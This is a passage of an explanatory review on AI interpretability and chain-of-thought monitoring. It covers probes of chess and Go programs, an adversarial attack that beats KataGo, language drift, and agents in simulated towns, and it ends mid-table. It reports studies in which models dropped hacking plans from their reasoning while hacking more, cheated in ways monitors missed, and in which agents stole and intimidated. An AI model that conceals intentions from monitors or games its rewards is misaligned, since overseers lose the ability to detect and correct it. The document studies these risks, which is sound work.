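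For most concepts, the probes' accuracy rose quickly over the first half of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell. For a few concepts, it also fell as training went on. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, has a formula for how seriously each side threatens the other. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network matched this formula more closely at first and then less closely. This is drift in the strict sense, but it may be harmless, since a stronger player could understand threats better than the people who wrote the formula. McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of those they found in later layers.

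AlphaZero did not learn to play chess the same way in every training run. In one well-known opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Many experts consider the Berlin and its main rival equally good. This is a small reason not to assume that strong networks always learn the same things, although two players can disagree about a move without having different concepts.

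### Are the deeper layers alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from another program, a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The paper calls the network's deep representations "alien" and argues that the ones that win games diverge from human thinking. The researchers probed four of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). In the early layers, the probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, which was sometimes no better than guessing.

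Lomasov and colleagues then turned to Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, and probes trained on standard chess did worse on them. The researchers put the further drop at 10 to 20%, but their detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. They inferred that the network relies on memorised patterns, which fits with its play dropping to nearer amateur level at Chess960. However, the probes themselves may have learned patterns that go with a concept only in standard chess.

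A failed probe is not enough evidence to call a program's concepts "alien". Suppose a layer represents a knight outpost by giving two of its numbers the same sign, both +1 or both −1, and represents its absence with opposite signs. The layer contains the information, but a probe that relies on a weighted sum can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe may also fail on a late layer because the concept is no longer needed there. Late layers produce the move, so they may represent "knight to e5" without the reasons for choosing it.

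Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small network that took a whole layer as input. It scored lower than the simple probes throughout, with 57% to 67% on standard positions against 77% to 86% for the best simple method. In principle, it could have matched a simple probe by ignoring most of its input, so its low scores suggest too few examples or poor training and are weak evidence about what the layer contains.

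Other researchers have found recognisable chess in the deep layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures. The network had switched to forcing checks by layer 9, then chose a quieter rook move and finally the correct knight sacrifice. The late layers favoured safe play, sometimes so strongly that the network discarded a winning sacrifice that an earlier layer had found. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost in this way.

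In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a version of Leela into thousands of simpler features. One feature in layer 14 marked the destination square of the network's preferred move with 99.2% precision, which is consistent with late layers choosing moves. Features in layer 13 tracked tactics such as attacks on the enemy king, but less exactly. Lin and colleagues chose these examples because people could interpret them, so it is unclear how typical they are. Neither study examined the network that Lomasov and colleagues probed, but they show that the late layers of a very strong program can contain concepts that chess players recognise.

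Olah's conjecture is about weaker and stronger networks, so comparing the layers of one network is also a weak test of it. AlphaZero's training history is a better test, and it shows that only some human concepts became harder to read from the network as the program improved.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move went against centuries of conventional wisdom and, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), opened up new strategies to human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a systematic method to look for more ideas like it in chess.

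They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something the program had learned only recently. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers, a vector *v*, that favoured the chosen line at every step. Writing *z*⁺ for the numbers in the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one:

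make |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … as small as possible, while *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

In a toy network with two internal numbers, the chosen line might produce (2, 5) and then (3, 1), while the rejected line produces (1, 6) and then (2, 4). The vector (1, 0) fits because it scores the chosen line higher both times, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails because it scores the chosen line lower both times, 5 against 6 and then 1 against 4. Keeping *v* small tends to reduce the weight it gives to irrelevant numbers.

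Most vectors found in this way are useless, or stand for something people already know. Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

**Teachability.** For each candidate concept, the researchers collected other positions that fitted the same vector and used some to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They then tested the student on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

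To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They solved one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

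| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, the resulting weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmasters called some of the ideas clever, and one called a plan "not natural".

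The evidence that the grandmasters learned something is fairly good, but it is less clear what they learned. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this, but there was none. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, which is to show people new positions and see whether they can predict when the concept applies.

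It is also debatable whether these concepts are foreign to people. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies and combines them, partly because it puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces. They admit that the puzzles for a single concept have no obvious common feature.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* stated that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study cannot support such a general claim, because the researchers first discarded every concept that a weaker network did not learn well from examples. Many of the discarded concepts were probably noise, but any that were very hard to teach would have been discarded too.

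### A shape that KataGo misjudges

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person but makes a mistake that amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. This program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to rescue the ring in time. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

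The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Extra search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of its games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

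KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that this method breaks down on large groups. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them, and found that a few of the network's internal numbers changed sharply. The network therefore has some information about rings, but still evaluates the danger incorrectly.

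Since December 2022, the developer has started a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers found new versions of the trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and the other was a new program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. The table shows how often each version lost to an attacker trained against it. The December 2023 version is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

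| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

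The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, reports that the attacker's success rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. A new attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions and 4% when it examined 4,096. The December 2023 version also had a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then lost far more.

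People find the different versions of the ring trick about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to stop the versions it had practised against, but this did not protect it well against new ones, which is good evidence that it lacked a general concept of the danger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself will rarely face an attack on a blind spot they share, so training does little to correct it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before their program did.

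KataGo is also hard to place on Olah's curve, which represents human-level skill as a single point, because a program can play a game far better than people and still lack one of their simpler concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no names for the concepts they had found. They noted that a truly new concept might need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. A useful word would apply in many contexts but still have a precise meaning. As a demonstration, they trained one word to control the length of a language model's answers and another to make its answers more varied.

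Hewitt explains the method in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add an invented word and adjust only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until requests containing the word produce answers like those in a set of examples. They can then ask the model to describe the word in English. To check a description, they substitute it for the invented word in a request and see whether the model behaves the same way.

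In an early experiment, the team trained a word on very terse, single-sentence answers and asked the model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms. It suggested "lack", which produced terse answers even though it looked like a mistake. Asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat". Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such terms machine-only synonyms.

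This neatly shows that a familiar word can have an unexpected use inside a model. It is weaker evidence that new words can reveal unfamiliar concepts, because people chose the examples and already understood short answers. Hewitt also says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

A deeper objection is that some concepts may not fit in a human mind, even if they have names. A chess concept might depend on 300 features of the board, each with its own weight. If it had a name, a player could ask a program whether it applied in a given position, but still couldn't spot it during a game. Similarly, many people can talk sensibly about inflation without being able to calculate it, because they trust the statisticians who do. Hubinger's assisted overseer would rely on the assistant in much the same way, and would need some means of checking it.

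Experiments can help show whether such concepts exist. It would be evidence for one if a network learned a concept easily from a set of examples, but expert players still could not recognise it after studying the same examples for a long time. The grandmasters' scores fell on two concepts, both of which had passed the teachability test with a student network. But the grandmasters had limited time to study and only about four puzzles per concept in each round, so the falls could easily be due to chance.

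## The written reasoning of language models

People studying a chess program have only its moves and internal numbers, but today's leading language models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. A person or another model can read this text, called a chain of thought, and may spot a mistake or a dishonest plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes reading the chain of thought as a promising safety method, though it will miss some misbehaviour.

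*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why people can monitor a language model's written reasoning. Models have to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems, and they struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to. The paper also names four threats to this monitoring: drift away from readable English, training that acts on the reasoning directly, training that affects it indirectly, and new designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

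### Why training leaves the wording free

Developers train models to reason largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In the simplest version, a correct final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. A model might write either of these before answering 16:

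- "The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = $12 and the pens cost 2 × 2 = $4, so the total is $16."
- "nb12 pn4 tot16"

Both earn a score of 1, so training has no reason to prefer the first.

Odd wording can also spread by accident. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Training then makes every word in the above-average attempts more likely, and every word in the below-average ones less likely. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and a strange word appears in three of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. The word is made more likely three times and less likely once, even if it had nothing to do with the result. Many such coincidences cancel out over a long training run, but the score doesn't pull the wording back towards ordinary English.

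Some developers also penalise long reasoning because it costs money to produce. This penalty favours shorter wording, so the second solution above would now score higher than the first.

### From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to GPT-6

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek found that penalizing the mixing made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) points out that bilingual people mix languages too, so mixing alone may not count as drift.

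The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, released that April, was stranger, with strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In its reasoning on a set of difficult science questions, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as it does on ordinary web pages. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some words in its models' reasoning had changed meaning during training.

Later OpenAI models have shown similar signs. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the phrase "Ear illusions" and lines that break off in stray punctuation. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that 0.55% of the pieces of text in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

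Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in denser text, which on rare occasions was almost illegible. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning was less useful for predicting its behaviour or catching misbehaviour. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon described an experiment in which a model stopped mentioning some of what it did in its reasoning.

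These reports do not establish a steady trend. They use different measures, and outsiders have seen only a small selection of most companies' reasoning texts. They also describe two different problems. A monitor can fail because it cannot understand the text or because the text leaves out what matters.

### Why AI prose is harder to read

Users see a model's answers more often than its reasoning, and many complain that the answers have become harder to follow too. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features of this kind in chats, coding sessions and essays by 14 models. Nine of these were at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five were small open models. Earlier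 research had linked the features to difficulty in reading. They included:

- things as subjects of verbs that usually need a person or an animal ("where this asymmetry bites");
- nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it");
- three or more nouns in a row ("horror movie soundtrack generator");
- relative clauses that leave out "that" or "which";
- pairs of words that rarely occur together.

All nine of the larger models paired verbs with unsuitable subjects and used rare combinations of words more often than film subtitles, posts on a question-and-answer site and student essays did. Clark and colleagues also used software to translate every sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the features became rarer, which suggests that the models had used them in place of more ordinary ways of saying the same thing. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because translation software tends to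 replace unusual wording whoever wrote it. But text from two small Llama models changed little, and within another family, Olmo, the effect grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions and again to the version trained to reason.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable answers rewards dense text. To test whether it could, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description allowed longer and shorter wordings, for example with or without an optional "that". When the score did not depend on length and nothing held the model near its starting point, the share of short wordings ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending only on the random start. In this small experiment, the score left the wording open. With any length penalty the researchers tried, every such run settled on the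 short form, choosing it over 98% of the time for the two trained constructions with "that". People tend to keep "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

The habit carried over to new phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. A second penalty, for moving away from the original model, slowed the change. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce compressed prose, but it cannot show that this happened to the large commercial models.

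Evidence also suggests that developers can reverse the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of these the margins of error did not overlap.

Clark and colleagues measured features of text and did not test how well people understood it. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) comes a little closer to doing so. It uses a model trained on people's eye movements to predict reading times for 496 human articles and AI rewrites of them. The rewrites had longer predicted reading times per word but slightly shorter times overall, because they contained fewer words. Dense prose may therefore save readers time, at least when they don't have to reread it to understand it.

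### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller tried to prove mathematically that training on final answers lets a model's language drift. They define language drift as

average of ln (P_people ÷ P_model)

Here P_people is the probability that people would write a particular combination of reasoning and answer, and P_model is the probability that the model would. This is a KL divergence, as in the experiments on reward models, but the average is over what people would write in response to each prompt instead of what the new system would write. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and grows when the model rarely writes things that people often write.

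**Training on answers allows unlimited drift.** A model could start out writing like people, then become increasingly likely during training to write the piece of reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by its best answer. Its score would never fall, because the score depends only on the answer. If the model still writes ordinary text half the time, its drift is about ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so once in 100 times, its drift is about ln 100, or 4.6, and there is no upper limit. The theorem shows only that this can happen.

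**Supervised training limits drift.** When a model learns from examples that include reasoning, training also scores it on the reasoning. If the model stops producing the kind of text in the examples, its score gets worse. Sullivan and Koller prove that this scoring keeps drift below some finite limit, assuming the examples come from a source that gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The limit may be high if the examples are far from ordinary language.

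**Any limit on drift also limits the score.** To get the highest possible score, a model must always give the best answer to every question. People sometimes give other answers, so P_model is zero for some texts that people write, and the drift is infinite. Loosening any limit that developers set would therefore allow a higher score.

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers may have to accept more and more language drift as models improve. The proof is valid but does not support that conclusion, because by this definition a model drifts whenever it makes fewer mistakes than people.

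Suppose people answer a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. A model has learned to reason exactly as the successful people do, in perfect English, and is right 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases it writes what the unsuccessful people write. Its drift is

0.6 × ln (0.6 ÷ 0.99) + 0.4 × ln (0.4 ÷ 0.01) = −0.30 + 1.48 = 1.18

| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
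| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 |
| 100% | infinite |

This model is right 99.99% of the time, and every sentence it writes is one that a person might have written. By this measure, it has still drifted further than a model that writes like an ordinary person one time in ten and produces gibberish the other nine times. The second model's drift is only about ln 10, or 2.30.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that in their third theorem the answers alone can cause the drift, but they insist that this is still language drift. They argue that if a model writes the same faulty reasoning as people and then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something else. This argument holds for such a model, but not for one that writes sound reasoning and then gives the answer that follows from it.

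A limit could also reduce accuracy only slightly. In the example, the model could still answer 99.99% of questions correctly under a limit of 3.01. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply the score rises as drift increases, and they did no experiments on the third theorem. The first theorem is more relevant to monitoring because its proof depends on the reasoning itself becoming unreadable.

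### Guessing an answer from half the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller also measured how training affects real models. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning on final answers or by supervised training on written solutions. They repeated each kind of training from five random starts. One model trained on final answers learned to write about the cost of a dog in place of the cost of grooming the dog.

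Nobody can calculate the probability of everything people might write, so the researchers used legibility as a substitute. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the first model would give. A guess counted as a success if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was right.

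The last two columns of the table sum up how much more legible the reasoning was after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. A negative number means it was less legible. The final column compares versions with similar accuracy, in case more accurate models are easier to predict.

| Model | Accuracy at start | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
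|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The starting figures include right answers after which the untrained models kept writing and invented further questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became less legible. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift mainly occurs when a task requires behaviour that is new to the model. This matters because developers want the most advanced models to solve problems that earlier ones could not.

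The researchers also had models read the reasoning of others trained in the same way from different random starts. For Llama and Gemma, models trained on final answers were worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than models trained on written solutions, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. A company therefore could not assume that a second model trained in the same way would interpret the first one's reasoning well.

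The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one set of problems and three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its skill at mathematics. The guessing test also measures more than language, since reasoning that skips a step could score badly even in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller add that none of their models came to write reasoning as hard to read as the worst published examples from large models.

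### Is illegible reasoning the default?

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, Jose reported illegible passages in the reasoning of many models. Performance fell considerably when Jose removed these passages, so the models seemed to make some use of them. An AI grader gave the reasoning of R1, DeepSeek's more polished successor to R1-Zero, an average illegibility score of 4.30, with higher scores meaning less legible text.

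A critic later reran the R1 experiment on a different company's computers. The average score fell to 2.28, the share of texts scoring 7 or more fell from about 20% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Both companies were supposed to be running the same model, so the first had probably set it up badly. Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims, but still thought it interesting that models could use text people find illegible. Jose also suspected, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models depended less on the set-up.

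That leaves o3 and related models as the main evidence for bizarre reasoning. Critics consider o3's style an accident of training, noting that models from many other companies, including some more capable than o3, reason in something close to ordinary English. Much of o3's repetition also looks useless, since a model that repeats one phrase 14 times is probably not calculating anything efficiently.

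Critics also doubt that the terse notes in other models' reasoning are the beginnings of a new language. When DeepSeek's V3.2 model worked on puzzles about animals, it abbreviated "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs". Models process text in pieces called tokens, and each of these abbreviations takes two tokens, while the whole word takes one. One passage of 92 tokens would have needed 89 with the words written out. The model was probably imitating the way people write hurried notes. In some of its Chinese, a character was replaced by another that sounds the same, an error people make when typing on a phonetic keyboard.

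Others reply that the models with readable reasoning are not a fair test, because their developers trained them to reason readably. DeepSeek trained R1 on examples of readable reasoning because R1-Zero's was hard to follow, and it rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language. Anthropic used to train its models' reasoning directly. It says it stopped with the Claude 4.5 models, but those models first learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and a mistake exposed some of the reasoning of several later models to the graders. Outsiders do not know what other companies did.

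This reply is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away almost any model with readable reasoning. Training aimed at the reasoning also doesn't reliably make it clearer. Researchers who studied o3 during training found that most of the empty repetition appeared only after a later stage of safety training, which acted on the reasoning.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. There is only weak evidence that training on answers normally produces gibberish, but better evidence that familiar words can take on new meanings. The second problem may be worse for a monitor, because gibberish is easy to notice. A large company could help settle the question by training two copies of one model on hard problems, training only one of them to be readable, and publishing random samples of both copies' reasoning from each stage.

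### Google's accidental penalty

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models when their written reasoning showed plans to cheat did not stop most misbehaviour. It led models to leave their intentions out of that reasoning, which made cheating harder for developers to detect.

Google found a similar effect by mistake. A grader that penalised reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) had access to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run with this fault. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed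 to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were about 1,260 at the end:

silent hacks at the start: 1,000 × 0.112 = 112
silent hacks at the end: 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks, and the model would have looked better behaved because it used fewer suspicious words. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although both were single runs and the run with the penalty was not part of any released model.

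This is an example of Goodhart's law. Mentions of hacking were a useful warning sign for monitors because the model had nothing to gain by leaving them out. Once the penalty was introduced, the model could avoid it by leaving them out.

### Training for legibility

Leaving a model's written reasoning ungraded during training removes one pressure to hide things, but it also lets the wording drift away from what people can understand. Developers could instead reward clear reasoning, but a grader who judges clarity may also favor a tidy story over an honest account of false starts and shortcuts.

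Narrow rules seem safer. A penalty for mixing English and Chinese pushes a model to change its language, but there is no obvious way it would push the model to conceal a plan, which can be described equally well in English. DeepSeek found that even a rule like this can lower performance. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the size of that loss, which the third theorem cannot predict, and on how much the clearer text helps a monitor.

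Developers can also filter the examples that a new model learns from. A new model often starts by imitating its predecessor's reasoning, so it may pick up the same odd words. Removing the strangest texts at this stage would take little effort and would not require a penalty during reinforcement learning. The effect might not last, however, because later training on answers would not constrain the wording. Filtering would also leave few examples if almost all of the older model's texts contained odd wording.

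Rewriting a model's reasoning in plain English helps readers only if the rewriter understands the original. If a word has changed meaning, a fluent rewrite could be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Testing monitorability

Monitorability tests directly measure how much a monitor learns from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of these tests and examined how the results changed with longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more initial training on text. OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and answers.

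In an invented example, researchers collect 100 cases where a model cheated and 100 where it did not. A monitor given only the model's actions catches 55 of the cheats, while one also given the reasoning catches 90. Each wrongly flags five of the honest cases. Access to the reasoning therefore catches 35 more cheats with no more false alarms, and researchers can repeat the test on each new model without having to decide whether its prose is "legible".

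A model can do worse on such a test even though it behaves better. Suppose the old model cheats on 200 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, so it misses 20. A new model cheats on 100 of every 10,000, but the monitor catches 70% of these cases, so it misses 30. A company that counted only the cases its monitor caught would see a fall from 180 to 70 and overestimate the improvement, because cheating fell only by half.

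OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra raise this concern. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs do not fully explain the decline.

Companies also have to run the right tests in time. A separate test, CoTControl, measures how well a model can control its own reasoning. According to Vincent Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on it than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet. Such control weakens one of the two foundations Korbak described, that models find it hard to leave things out.

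Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a gloomy assessment in September 2026. Monitoring written reasoning had been OpenAI's main way of checking how well its models' good behaviour carried over to new situations. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users partly so that it would never come under pressure to make it presentable. But Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes:

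- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

All three problems could get worse even if every model wrote perfect English with no strange vocabulary, and a rule requiring readable reasoning would do little about any of them.

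Pachocki thought the problems could be overcome. OpenAI is working on ways to make reasoning easier to monitor again, and on monitors that also read a model's internal activity. In the meantime, Pachocki expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer.

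## Groups of AI agents left running for weeks

Pachocki worried that models now do some of their reasoning in messages to other AIs. In 2026, the New York company Emergence twice filled simulated towns with AI agents and left them running for about two weeks. In the second run the agents coined phrases that the researchers often could not follow, and newspapers reported that AI had invented a secret language.

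### The simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first run, in which five copies of one town, each with ten agents, ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools to send messages, write blog posts, run code, pay each other, steal and burn down buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. A proposal that won 70% of a town hall vote could change the rules or delete an agent. The weather followed New York's, and the agents could read real news. The platform logged every action, message, memory entry and vote.

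All ten Claude agents survived without a punch, theft or arson, and cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals. The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to keep themselves alive. The Gemini agents all survived but committed 683 crimes, according to Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbours. The company's summary more dramatically states that peaceful Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. According to the paper, the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, which is too few to show much. The Grok agents changed far more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Both comparisons use one representative run of each town.

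The instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, while warning that violence was criminal. They also told one agent in each town to manufacture "productive conflict". The crime figures therefore partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

The reports of a new language come from the second run. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), an El País article, describes eight towns of ten agents that ran for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single newer model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth mixed models. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the second run added a central bank and a reputation system, which gave the agents more reason to talk about trust.

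### "The ledger remembers"

In one town, an agent began warning others that "the ledger remembers", meaning that their past actions were on record and would count against them. Other agents picked up the phrase and soon used it without explaining it. Several phrases spread this way.

| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
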